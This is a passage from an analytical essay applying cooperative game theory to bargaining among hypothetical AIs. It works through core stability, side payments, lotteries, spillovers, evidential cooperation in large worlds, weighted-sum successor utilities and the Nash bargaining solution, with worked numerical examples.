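Without payments, the core is empty. A and B can leave, build two generators and get 4/3 each. To stop them, a plan must give at least one of them 4/3, which takes at least one generator. C then gets at most 0, but it could get 1/3 by leaving and building a battery. The same conflict arises in mixed plans with fractions of a generator.

Martínez Mori and Toriello don't consider payments in this example, but they are easy to add. Suppose all three AIs build batteries, which gives each 1, and C pays 1/3 to A and 1/3 to B. The payoffs are then 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3. A and B have the 8/3 they could get as a pair, and C has what it could get alone. A and C have 5/3 between them but could get only 4/3 as a pair, because a generator helps A exactly as much as it hurts C. The same is true of B and C. No coalition can do better, so the division is in the core. The core also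 contains every other division that gives C 1/3 and splits the remaining 8/3 so that A and B each get at least 1.

Payments help because C loses less by paying A and B than by accepting a generator. If the three AIs build a generator instead of a battery, A and B gain 1/3 each and C loses 1. With a payment, A and B gain the same amount and C loses only 2/3. But C needs to pay with something that A and B value and that doesn't disturb its telescopes. Budget that A could spend on another generator wouldn't work, because C would be funding the vibration it wants to avoid.

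The agreement is weak because all three AIs would do equally well apart. A and B would get 4/3 each from their generators, and C would get 1/3 from its battery. Payments remove the reason to leave, but no one gains by staying, so even a small cost of running the joint site would empty the core again.

Subsidies for staying and penalties for leaving, which Martínez Mori and Toriello mention, can also make a division stable without payments. In this game, an extra quarter unit of budget for the joint site would be enough. The three AIs could then build three quarters of a generator and two and a half batteries, which would give them 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3. Alternatively, a penalty of 1/12 for each AI that leaves would make three quarters of a generator and two and a quarter batteries stable, with payoffs of 5/4, 5/4 and 1/4.

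Similar goals would not necessarily solve the problem. Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that adding copies of the good that everyone likes does not change the game. With 100 interchangeable kinds of battery, A and C would agree about 100 of the 101 goods. The cosine similarity of their valuations, a standard measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1, would be about 0.92. The core would still be empty without payments, because the AIs could build as many generators as before.

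### An AI that can buy a vote

In Kaneko and Wooders' majority vote, plan x gives A and B 10 each, plan y gives C 15, and the losing side gets nothing.

Without payments, x is stable. C would need A or B to vote for y, but either of them would lose 10 by doing so. Plan y is unstable because A and B both gain by switching to x. Drawing lots between the plans doesn't help C either, since x already gives A and B the most that any lottery could.

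With payments, C can buy a vote. Suppose the AIs start with x and payoffs of 10, 10 and 0.

| New majority | Plan | Payment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | y | C pays A 11 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | x | B pays A 2 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| B and C | y | C pays B 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| A and B | x | None | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both members of each new majority gain from the change, yet four changes bring the AIs back to where they started. Different payments would not end the cycle. A and B can secure 20 together, and C can secure 15 with either of them. Satisfying all three pairs would take half of 20 + 15 + 15, or 25, but the best plan produces only 20. The core is therefore empty, as Kaneko and Wooders show.

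If C valued y at 10 or less, it could not offer A or B enough to give up x, and (10, 10, 0) would be the only division in the core even with payments. If C values y at more than 10, the core is empty. C only has to care about the choice more than one of the others does, not more than both combined, because it needs only one more vote.

According to Kaneko and Wooders, Kaneko proved in 1975 that a majority voting game with payments between voters has a non-empty core only if a single alternative gives every majority its highest total. The voters then choose that alternative and pay each other nothing. If no such alternative exists, no agreement is stable when payments are allowed. In these games, payments therefore never stabilize an agreement that would be unstable without them.

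*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) models a market in which people buy and sell votes, and assumes that they know which of two alternatives the majority prefers. In equilibrium, only the voter with the strongest preference on each side tries to buy votes, each seeking enough to control the decision alone. Casella and Turban find that this gives the minority a systematic advantage. The voters trade individually, not in coalitions, but the minority can win an election it would otherwise lose, just as C can with payments.

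### Goals that need a minimum amount

In the next hypothetical example, AIs can transfer compute freely, but it doesn't work as money. A, B and C hold one unit each. Each needs two units to achieve its goal and has no other use for compute. Its utility is 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. There are three units in total, so only one AI can succeed.

Suppose B gives its unit to A, which then succeeds. B and C could take back their two units and leave, but only one of them could then succeed. The other would still get 0, so it has no reason to join. The division is therefore in the core, and so are the corresponding divisions in which B or C succeeds.

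This kind of stability is weak. If each AI is left with one unit, no coalition can make all its members strictly better off, so that division is also in the core, even though no AI achieves anything. If an AI would join a coalition whenever it lost nothing by doing so, B and C could leave, and no division would be stable.

Game theorists often avoid this ambiguity by assuming non-levelness, which means that if a coalition can make one member better off without hurting the others, it can make all its members better off. Bhattacharya (2022), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, objects that this introduces some transferability into games that are supposed to have none. The condition fails here because B and C cannot share a success.

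The result also depends on spare compute being worthless. If each additional unit brought even a tiny benefit, the one-resource proof would apply. The only stable division (the core) would then give each AI one unit, and no AI would achieve its main goal. Any other division leaves some pair with fewer than two units between them, and that pair could do better by leaving with its own units.

Now suppose the AIs can draw lots and are bound by the result. Probability then works as a currency, as in the dispute over enclosing the stars, because an AI can give another some of its chance of success. *Beyond Cake Cutting* (2022) states the general principle that lotteries can reach any weighted average of the utilities available without them.

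The three AIs can now split a total expected utility of 1 however they like, but so can any pair, since two units are enough for one success. If all three draw lots with equal chances, each has an expected utility of 1/3. A and B can leave and toss a coin for their two units, which gives each 1/2. C can then offer A a 60% chance and keep 40% for itself. Keeping every pair from leaving would take a total of 1.5, but only 1 is available, so the core is empty. Kaneko and Wooders' game of dividing a dollar by majority vote has the same payoffs.

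A lottery is fairer than letting one AI win outright, but it also lets B and C share the benefits of leaving. Their threat to leave works only if the loser of the lottery has to hand over its unit. If the loser could refuse, neither B nor C would have a reason to leave, and A's win would be stable again. An agreement can therefore be more stable when the AIs can't make binding promises, because they can't form rival agreements.

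The number of AIs matters too. If four AIs hold one unit each, two can succeed, and a lottery can give everyone a 50% chance. No coalition can improve on this, because at most half of any group can succeed. With an odd number of AIs, one unit is left over, and the core is empty. But the gain from leaving shrinks as the group grows. If 101 AIs draw lots for 50 successes, each has about a 49.5% chance, and two that leave and pair up can raise their chances only to 50%.

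This fits a more favourable view of lotteries among economists. In *Lottery Equilibrium*, Mollner and Weyl show that simple lotteries between two levels of wealth can solve problems caused by indivisible goods in an economy with a continuum of traders. In a finite economy, these lotteries make supply and demand match approximately. The match improves as the economy grows, but three AIs are too few to rely on it.

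### When drawing lots creates a stable division

*Cores and Competitive Equilibria with Indivisibilities and Lotteries* (Garratt and Qin, 1996) gives an example, drawn from a 1974 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf, in which lotteries have the opposite effect. Each of three traders owns three houses and wants a particular combination of three. Only one pair can make a useful trade at a time, and the trader left out gets nothing.

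| Trading pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C and A | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Without lotteries, the core is empty. If A and B trade, B can get 2 instead of 1 by trading with C, and C gets 1 instead of nothing. C can then do better by trading with A, and A can then do better by trading with B.

Suppose the three traders draw lots to decide which pair trades, with each pair equally likely. Each trader then expects (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. If A and B leave to trade on their own, A gets 2, but B gets only 1 and has no reason to go. In every other pair, one member likewise gains nothing by leaving. A lottery within a pair doesn't help, because the pair's one useful trade already gives both members the most they can get from each other. Lotteries help only the three traders together, so (1, 1, 1) is stable.

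Allowing payments would make the core empty again. Each pair could then divide its 3 units freely, so A and B could leave the lottery and take 1.5 each. To keep every pair from leaving, the three traders would need 4.5 units in total, but together they make only 3. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same pair payoffs as an example of a game whose core is empty both with and without transferable utility.

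A lottery between plans is therefore a more limited way to divide gains than money. In the threshold game, it lets a pair divide its gains in any proportion, but in the trading game, it gives a pair no new options.

Even without money, a mediator could get two traders to leave the three-way lottery. Roger Myerson proposed a version of the core in which a mediator can choose at random which coalition leaves. *The inner core and the strictly inhibitive set*, by Qin (1993), studies such plans, which work if each player expects to gain on average when chosen. Suppose the mediator picks each pair with equal probability and tells the traders only whether they are in it. A trader in the chosen pair has an even chance of getting 2 or 1, so it expects 1.5, which is more than the 1 it expects from the three-way lottery. Both members therefore agree to leave. The plan works only if they commit before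 learning who their partner is, because if B knew that its partner was A, it would expect no more than 1 and would have no reason to leave.

In a simpler market, where each trader owns one house and wants only one, Garratt and Qin prove that every allocation that is stable without lotteries remains stable with them. If a coalition could use a lottery to make all its members better off, each member would have some chance of getting a house it preferred to its current one. Suppose each member points to the owner of such a house. Following the pointing from owner to owner must eventually lead back to someone already visited. The traders in that loop could swap houses directly and all be better off, so the original allocation would not have been stable. The argument doesn't apply to the threshold game because no division of two units can make both members of a pair succeed.

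Choosing randomly between two stable allocations can still produce an unstable result. In another of Garratt and Qin's examples, two of the four traders own each other's favourite house. In one stable allocation, the first of the two gets its favourite and the other gets its second choice, and in another the reverse happens. If the traders toss a coin between these allocations, neither of the two is sure of getting its favourite, so the two leave and swap houses.

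Trade in freely divisible goods leads to balanced games under Scarf's assumptions, but trade in lotteries may not. Garratt and Qin (1997) prove in *On a market for coalitions with indivisible agents and lotteries* that lottery markets can generate any game in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. The threshold game with lotteries is one such game.

### Limits on deals between pairs

Payments can help a pair leave, so anything that makes payments harder for pairs might restore stability. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) develops this idea for three parties with transferable utility.

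Robson starts with a test for three parties. Each coalition's gain from cooperation is its value minus the sum of what each member can get alone. The test divides each pair's gain by the gain of all three. If the grand coalition is at least as productive as any split, the core is non-empty exactly when the three fractions add up to 2 or less.

With payments, the generator game gives 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, so it passes. The voting game gives 1 + ¾ + ¾ = 2.5, and the threshold game with lotteries gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so both fail. Robson calculates that if every combination of fractions between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the core is non-empty five times out of six, but there is no reason to expect AIs' opportunities to follow that distribution. If any two AIs can do nearly everything that three can, all the fractions are close to 1 and the core is empty.

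Robson applies the test to an example that Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published in 1981. Two factories pollute a neighbourhood. Alone, the factories can get 3 and 8, and the residents can get 24. The two factories together can get 15, the residents and the first factory 31, and the residents and the second factory 36. All three can get 40 by shutting both factories. Satisfying all the pairs would take half of 15 + 31 + 36, or 41, which is 1 more than the three can get, so the core is empty.

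Suppose that an agreement costs 2⅔ to make between two parties and 3 among all three. The pairs could then get 12⅓, 28⅓ and 33⅓ on their own, so the three parties together need at least half the sum of these, or 37, to keep every pair from leaving. Exactly 37 remains after they pay for the three-way agreement. The core therefore contains one division, which gives the factories 3⅔ and 8⅔ and the residents 24⅔. Everyone does better than they would alone, even after spending 3 units on the agreement.

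Aivazian and Callen argued in 2003 that transaction costs could not create a stable division where the core is empty, but Robson notes that they assumed a special formula for these costs. Costs can restore stability if they are high enough for pairs relative to the whole group. Ownership rules can also restore it. In the same example, if the factories needed the residents' permission to pollute, the residents could secure all 40 alone, and the only division in the core would give them everything.

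In the extreme case, payments and lotteries bind only if all three AIs agree to them. All the examples so far would then have a stable division. In the generator game, C could still compensate A and B. In the voting game, C could no longer buy a single vote, so x would be stable. In the threshold game, the AIs could draw lots with equal chances, and no pair could leave and toss its own coin. The difficulty would be keeping pairs from setting up their own payment system.

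### Comparing the games

Payments and lotteries never reduce what a coalition can do, because its members can choose not to use them. But they can affect the whole group and its rivals very differently.

| Game and currency | What all three gain | What pairs gain | Core without the currency | Core with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators, payments | C can compensate A and B at a lower cost | They can redistribute, but A and B's total stays at 8/3 | Empty | Includes (4/3, 4/3, 1/3) |
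| Voting, payments | Any split of 20 | Any split of 20 for A and B, or of 15 for C and a partner | (10, 10, 0) | Empty |
| Threshold goals, lotteries | Any split of one expected success | Any split of one expected success | Includes (1, 0, 0) | Empty |
| Three traders, lotteries | An equal chance for each pair to trade | Nothing | Empty | Includes (1, 1, 1) |
| Three traders, payments | Any split of 3 | Any split of 3 | Empty | Empty |

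A currency creates new candidates for a stable division when it lets all three AIs together reach new combinations of payoffs. It eliminates candidates when it lets a pair reach new combinations on their own. Whether a stable division exists depends on which effect is larger, so transferable utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

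## When an agreement among some AIs harms the rest

In the generator game, C could leave for a quiet site where no generators would disturb its telescopes. Suppose instead that the vibration reaches every site and every battery benefits everyone. Then, whether or not C joins an agreement, A and B's generators hurt it, and A and B benefit from any battery it builds. These effects of a coalition's actions on the payoffs of players outside it are called spillovers.

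With spillovers, a coalition's own resources no longer determine V(S). If A and B leave and build two generators, they get 4/3 each from those. If C then builds a battery, each gets another 1/3, for a total of 5/3, but C could instead leave its budget unspent. So whether V(AB) includes (5/3, 5/3) depends on C, which is outside the coalition.

### Assuming the worst

The most cautious answer is that a coalition may count on a combination of payoffs only if it has a joint plan that gives every member at least that much whatever the outsiders do. This idea is behind the alpha-core and goes back to Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg, who introduced NTU games in 1960. Scarf proved in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution* (1971) that the alpha-core is non-empty if players can mix their plans freely and have continuous, quasi-concave utilities.

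The generator game meets these conditions. One of its stable plans, a generator and two batteries, gives A and B 4/3 each and C nothing.

- A and B can be sure of only 4/3 each if they leave, because C might build nothing.
- C can be sure of only −1 alone. A and B might build two generators, which would cost it 4/3, and its own battery would bring back 1/3.
- A and C can build two batteries, worth 2/3 to C, but B might build a generator that cancels this. C would end up with 0 at best, so it has no reason to leave with A. The same is true of C and B.
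- A or B alone can be sure of only 2/3.

All three together cannot improve on the plan either, since more generators would hurt C and fewer would hurt A and B. The division (4/3, 4/3, 0) is therefore in the alpha-core, although the game without spillovers had an empty core. Every plan with between one and two generators and batteries for the rest is also in the alpha-core, up to (5/3, 5/3, −1).

C stays in the agreement because A and B would build generators if it left, simply because they like generators. A and B stay at 4/3 each only because C might leave its budget idle if they left, though C would also lose 1/3 by doing so. If they expect C to build its battery regardless, they leave because they expect to get 5/3 each.

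| Assumption about outsiders | A and B count on | C alone counts on | Stable plans without payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | 4/3 each | 1/3 | None |
| Outsiders do their worst | 4/3 each | −1 | One to two generators, batteries for the rest |
| Outsiders do what suits them best | 5/3 each | −1 | Two generators and one battery |

The plan in the last row is what the three would build with no agreement. Payments would improve on it. If all three built batteries and C paid A and B 2/3 each, the payoffs would be 5/3, 5/3 and −1/3, and no coalition could do better under the same assumption.

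Some results in earlier sections depend on an unstated assumption that outsiders will do whatever is worst for a coalition. Martínez Mori and Toriello credit a coalition only with the goods it makes itself, even though its members could also use public goods made by outsiders. When no AI dislikes any good, the worst outsiders can do is make nothing, so the stable divisions in their theorem are alpha-core divisions. An AI that expected the others to keep making goods might not accept those divisions.

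### Cooperation without contact

Treutlein discusses the problem of outsiders among civilisations that are too far apart to affect one another. The universe may be large enough to contain many such civilisations, and some of their members may reason in much the same way, even if they want different things.

Treutlein starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two AIs with identical source code. Each AI does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Because they share the same code, each AI's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should act on such evidence, so each AI should cooperate even though neither can influence the other.

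According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Caspar Oesterheld extended this reasoning to distant civilisations in 2017 with a proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent gives some of its resources to other agents' goals, and takes its decision to do so as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing something for its own goal. The agents do this without messages, contracts or inspections.

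This might give agents a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't determine the terms. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises by 1 for each unit that either of them spends on her goal. If one of them spends y units on Bob's goal, that spending adds √(2y) to Bob's utility, so each further unit from the same person adds less.

When both look after themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. It would be more efficient for each to spend the same amount on Bob, because his returns from each of them diminish separately. If each spends y units on him, the payoffs are

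Alice: 15 − 2y, and Bob: 2√(2y).

Both do at least as well as before for any y between 1.25 and 2.5. At y = 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gets 3.16, the same as he had before. At y = 2.5, Alice gets the same 10 she had before and Bob gets 4.47. Even if Alice is confident that Bob will compromise if she does, she still has to work out which compromise he has in mind, and he has the same problem with her.

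Treutlein shows that to reach the Pareto frontier, all the agents must maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. In the example, each value of y corresponds to a different weight on Bob's utility, and the correlation between the agents doesn't determine which weight to use. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* lists features that would make a joint policy easy to coordinate on, including a fair division of the gains. He also wants the policy to be either a natural focal point or robust to agents calculating slightly different versions of it.

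With three or more agents, some of them might settle on a compromise that leaves the others out. To test for this, Treutlein needs an assumption about what the agents outside a coalition would do.

### A guarantee for separate contributions

His main result is for additively separable utilities, which are a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's actions:

uᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ).

Here aⱼ is player j's action and uᵢⱼ is its value to player i. The assumption suits agents in separate regions, where one agent's actions can't change the effects of another's. It excludes agents that care about the average happiness of everyone in the universe, or that value each copy of a good less the more copies exist anywhere. AIs on one planet will often violate it, for instance if A's chips are useless without B's power plant. The generator game satisfies it, because a generator adds or subtracts the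 same amount whatever else the AIs build.

When utilities are separable, a coalition's assumption about outsiders can be written as a table of numbers. Let m_BA be the amount that A expects to get from B's actions when A is in a coalition and B isn't. The alpha-core sets m_BA to the lowest amount that B could provide. Treutlein proves that the alpha-core is the largest of the cores defined this way, because a coalition that expects less from outsiders can block fewer divisions.

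He considers threats undesirable, so he also defines a stricter core. Its table uses the lowest amount B would provide to A under any Pareto-optimal compromise in any coalition B could join. B may pursue its goals at A's expense, but it may not waste its own resources just to hurt A.

Treutlein proves that this stricter core is never empty when utilities are additively separable. By Scarf's 1967 theorem, he only has to show that the game is balanced, and the case of the three pairs shows how that works. Suppose each pair can count on its members' part of some combination of payoffs (a, b, c). Let each AI divide its resources or its time equally between what it would do with one partner and what it would do with the other. A then receives half of each of three amounts:

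- In the plan for A and B, these two AIs provide A with at least a − m_CA, since A expected the rest from C.
- In the plan for A and C, they provide A with at least a − m_BA.
- In the plan for B and C, these two provide A with at least m_BA + m_CA. Their plan is an efficient compromise, and the table contains the least that A could get from any such compromise.

Adding the three halves gives

½(a − m_CA) + ½(a − m_BA) + ½(m_BA + m_CA) = a.

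The same holds for B and C, so the three AIs together can reach (a, b, c). Other balanced collections work the same way, with their own weights.

The third amount makes this argument more general than the resource-pooling proof. That proof required whatever the other AIs made for themselves to be worth at least zero to A, but here it only has to be worth at least what A was already expecting when it considered leaving. AIs may therefore strongly dislike one another's products and still have a stable division, provided that they cannot escape the harm by leaving.

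The table is still pessimistic because it uses the worst case for each member separately. In the generator game, if A and C consider leaving together, A has to assume that B will build a battery, and C has to assume that B will build a generator. B has only one unit, so it cannot build both.

### Expecting the others to act alone

A more natural assumption might be that once someone leaves, each AI outside the coalition does whatever is best for its own goals. If everyone acts this way, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own actions. Treutlein shows that under this assumption the core can be empty, even with additively separable utilities.

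In his example, which is easier to follow with a story attached, A and B each choose among three projects:

| Project | A's work gives A, B, C | B's work gives A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |
| A venture that suits A and B | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| A survey that suits everyone | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |

C has one useful project, which gives it 5 and the others nothing. If all three act alone, A and B run their own experiments, C benefits from the data, and the payoffs to A, B and C are 5, 5 and 15. The survey would be better for everyone, at 6, 6 and 17. But A and B can do better with their joint venture, which gives them 8 each and leaves C with 5.

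Suppose C believes that if it left, A and B would go back to their own experiments. C then counts on getting 15, while A and B count on 8 each. The three cannot achieve (8, 8, 15), because A and B can both get 8 only by putting everything into the venture, which leaves C with 5.

Treutlein stops there, but keeping just one of the pair at 8 would be enough to hold it in place. That turns out to be impossible too. Suppose A gets at least 8. B must get at least 5, which it can secure alone, and C must get at least 15. Counting A's payoff twice, the three need

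2 · 8 + 5 + 15 = 36.

By the same count, no action by A or B is worth more than 15, and C's project is worth 5, so they can reach at most 35. The same argument holds with A and B swapped, so the core is empty.

Payments would not help. A and B can make 16 together, so they would have to receive at least that much, and C would still want 15. That adds up to 31, but the three can produce at most the survey's 29.

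If C walked away, A and B would still have good reason to start their venture, and C would get 5 instead of 15. Under Treutlein's stricter core, C therefore expects only 5 from leaving, and (8, 8, 5) is stable. The count above limits C to at most 14 in any stable division, so C does worse in every stable agreement than it would if nobody cooperated.

Treutlein takes this as a strong reason not to measure gains from cooperation against the Nash equilibrium. He suggests measuring them against the best each agent could do alone if the others made the efficient compromises that were worst for it, which is 5 for each agent here. Every division in his stricter core gives each agent at least that much, but a bargaining rule that starts from this baseline may still select a division outside the core.

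Once C has realistic expectations, payments become useful again. The three can carry out the survey, and C can pay A and B 3 each, which gives payoffs of (9, 9, 11). All three prefer this to (8, 8, 5), and no coalition can block it under Treutlein's assumption about outsiders. AIs on the same planet could make such payments, but agents in separate parts of the universe cannot, because nothing can pass between them.

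### Stability that rests on fear

AIs with separable utilities are guaranteed a stable agreement only if each AI expects little from those it leaves behind, and that expectation can be too pessimistic.

Suppose A, B and C each have one unit to spend. A unit spent on a private project is worth 1 to its owner, and a unit spent on a shared library is worth 2/3 to each of the three. If all three spend on the library, each gets 2. If A leaves, B and C would still gain by building the library together, since each would get 4/3 instead of the 1 from a private project. If A expects this, it can spend its unit on its private project, use their library, and get 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

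B and C could reason in the same way. Keeping all three from leaving would take 7, but they can produce at most 6, so no division is stable under this expectation. In the alpha-core and in Treutlein's stricter core, A instead assumes that B and C might drop the library. It can then count on only 1 if it leaves, so it stays.

Whether an agreement that survives only because of that assumption is stable depends on whether the other AIs would have a reason to cause the harm besides punishment. A and B would build their generators even if they had no wish to punish C, and the same is true of the joint venture in Treutlein's example. If C stays in an agreement to avoid these outcomes, it is judging its alternatives accurately, and the agreement is as stable as any other. With the shared library, though, B and C would each have to give up 1/3 to make A regret leaving, and they would have no reason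 to do that once A had left.

The other AIs might still carry out a threat against A if they had committed to it in advance, or if they expected to need a reputation for following through. Treutlein points out that threats usually require the ability to commit to an action one would rather not take, and that rational agents arguably should refuse to give in to coercion. If A refuses on principle, the threat doesn't change A's behavior, and carrying it out leaves everyone worse off.

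The alpha-core is more informative when it is empty. Every division then gives some coalition a reason to leave, even if its members expect the worst that outsiders could do. A division's membership in the alpha-core is much weaker evidence of stability, because it may depend on a punishment that no one would carry out.

Correlated decisions would give A a reason to stay even if no one threatened to punish it for leaving. If the three AIs reason alike, A's decision to leave is evidence that B and C are leaving too, so A should expect 1 from leaving and 2 from staying. This works only if the AIs' decisions are correlated despite their different goals.

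### Doubts about correlated decisions

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) is sceptical that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and he thinks the same probably applies to advanced superintelligences. He doubts that the decisions of agents with different values are correlated enough to matter. On his model of decision-making, agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't.

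Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues for a similar conclusion in more detail. He accepts the theory but thinks that correlation between decisions is fragile. It requires two agents to have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Even one person on two different days may not meet these conditions, because people react to the same argument differently depending on their mood and who presents it.

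Whatever makes two agents similar enough to be correlated is also likely to give them similar values. Buhler compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually inherited those traits from a common ancestor and only rarely evolved them separately. The few correlated agents with different values would be hard to identify, so someone who tried to help them might easily help the wrong goals and get nothing back.

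Treutlein's model can show how much this matters. A compromise brings an agent gains from those with other goals, but it also brings losses, because agents who share its goal give some of their resources away too. Both are weighted by how common the agent thinks each group is. Suppose there are two goals with square-root returns, and each agent believes that a share p of the others whose decisions match its own have the other goal. If everyone gives away a fraction y of its resources, an agent's expected utility from each of the others is

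(1 − p)√(1 − y) + p√y.

| Share with the other goal (p) | Best fraction to give away (y) | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

With square-root returns, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of p as p falls, which Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, it shrinks more slowly. If DiGiovanni and Buhler are right that p is small, agents with square-root returns should hardly change what they do.

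Buhler mentions the possible reply that even a tiny share of correlated agents with other values could offer large gains if the total number of agents is enormous or infinite. In Treutlein's model, however, a larger population multiplies gains and losses alike, so the percentages in the table stay the same.

A better reply is that an AI's reasoning and goals can have different origins. Developers could train two systems from the same base model and give them different objectives. Such systems might process evidence in nearly the same way while pursuing different goals, which is rare among animals and people. How closely their decisions would match is an empirical question that depends on how much an AI's goals influence the rest of its reasoning.

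A, B and C also need correlation less than Treutlein's distant agents do, since they can talk, sign agreements and watch what the others build. His existence theorem uses only the payoffs, so it applies to them whether or not their decisions are correlated. But without correlation, they would need another way to stop an AI from using the shared library after leaving it, such as a binding contract or access controls.

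## Choosing a division without a common unit

The core of the 48-unit game contains every division in which nobody gets more than 18 units, so stability alone does not determine who gets what. If the AIs measure their shares in compute, 16 units each is an obvious proposal. If A counts theorems, B counts genomes and nothing passes between them at a fixed rate, they have no equal split to propose. They need another way to choose, preferably one that picks a division in the core.

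### Merging into one system

Contributors to online forums about AI have proposed that AIs with different goals could jointly build a successor with a compromise goal and hand over their resources to it. The AIs could also rewrite their own goals to match the compromise, provided each could verify the others' changes. If this worked, it would also remove the commitment problem.

The successor's utility function would be a weighted sum of the original ones:

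U = w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B + w_C · u_C.

Treutlein bases this form on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the successor rates one plan or gamble at least as highly as another whenever every AI does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the AIs' utility functions, with no negative weights.

AIs that keep their own resources also need to agree on the weights. Suppose A's site could produce 2 more genomes by giving up one theorem, while B's site could produce 3 more. If A's site produces one more theorem and B's site produces one fewer, the total number of theorems stays the same and there is one more genome. This opportunity disappears only when theorems can be exchanged for genomes at the same rate at both sites, which happens if both AIs maximise the same weighted sum. Treutlein's proof assumes additively separable utilities and smooth frontiers. At a kink in a frontier,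 slightly different weights can lead to the same plan.

Choosing the weights is the original bargaining problem in another form. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, each spends y units on Bob's goal. If Alice's utility has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of w, the best choice is y = w²/2. Both do at least as well as they would without a deal if w is between about 1.58 and 2.24. Within that range, Alice prefers the lowest w and Bob prefers the highest.

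Weights help even less when the AIs do have a currency. If each AI's utility is the number of units it gets, equal weights give every division of the 48 units the same total, so the successor has no reason to prefer 16 each to 48 for A. If one AI's weight is the largest, that AI gets everything, as one person did in Shubik's example. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) discusses this problem for a machine that serves two parties, and suggests adjusting their utility functions slightly so that the frontier is curved.

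### Putting goals on the same scale

AIs can avoid haggling over weights by deriving them from their utility functions. For example, they could rescale their utilities so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes, and then add them up. Treutlein notes an argument for this from William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who show that under strong assumptions about ignorance, equal variances give everyone the same chance of changing the result.

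Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than having no deal. In his example, A and B each have two options, with these payoffs to A and B:

| | B takes its first option | B takes its second option |
|---|---|---|
| A takes its first option | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| A takes its second option | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Each AI does best by taking its first option, whatever the other does, so without a deal both get 0. The two utility functions already have the same variance if all four outcomes are weighted equally. The largest sum is 2, where A loses 1 and B gains 3. A would refuse this, and B cannot compensate A, because B's only other option leaves both worse off. If B could transfer 2 units to A, each would gain 1. Maximising the normalised sum therefore selects a plan that would make sense with side payments, which these AIs cannot make.

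The variances also depend on which outcomes the AIs include. Adding an option that would be disastrous for B would spread out B's utilities and make its gain of 3 count for less, even though B would never take that option.

### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Fixed weights can also fail when the AIs have different beliefs. In Critch's example, two people own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. The first person is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90% sure that it will look green.

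If the robot always splits the cake, each person gets a utility of 20. Both would prefer a bet in which the first person gets the whole cake if it looks red and the second gets it if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27 by their own estimate.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. If the first person's weight is r and the second's is 1 − r, giving everything to the first is worth 30r, splitting is worth 20, and giving everything to the second is worth 30(1 − r). The robot always splits the cake if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the person with the greater weight. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔, it could use the colour to break the tie, but one of the two would still expect no more than 20.

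Critch proves that the machine reaches the Pareto frontier only if it evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the machine's observations. If the two people start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 · 0.9 and 0.5 · 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, and the first person gets the cake. If the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes and Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights is correct.

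Over time, this rule favours the AI that predicts better. If A repeatedly gives a probability of 0.6 to what happens and B gives it 0.5, then after 50 observations A's weight relative to B's has grown by a factor of about 9,100. B would then have a strong reason to leave if the AIs still held their own resources, but a successor that already controls everything could keep applying the rule.

The bet also seems more beneficial than it is. If red and green are equally likely, each person gets 15 on average, which is less than the 20 from splitting the cake. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but AIs that could share all their evidence might have few such disagreements.

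### The Nash solution

Bargaining theory skips the weights and picks an outcome directly. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Let dᵢ be what player i gets if there is no agreement, and xᵢ what it gets from a proposed one. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains,

(x₁ − d₁) · (x₂ − d₂) · … · (xₙ − dₙ),

among those that leave nobody worse off than without an agreement.

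This rule needs no common unit. If A counts its theorems in hundredths, both x_A and d_A become 100 times as large, so the product does too for every possible outcome, and the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to A's utility makes no difference either, because the constant cancels out in x_A − d_A.

For Alice and Bob, the solution is y ≈ 1.85. Alice gets about 11.3 instead of 10, and Bob gets about 3.84 instead of 3.16. A joint successor that gave Bob's utility a weight of 1.92 would choose the same outcome, but here the weight is a result of the calculation rather than an input.

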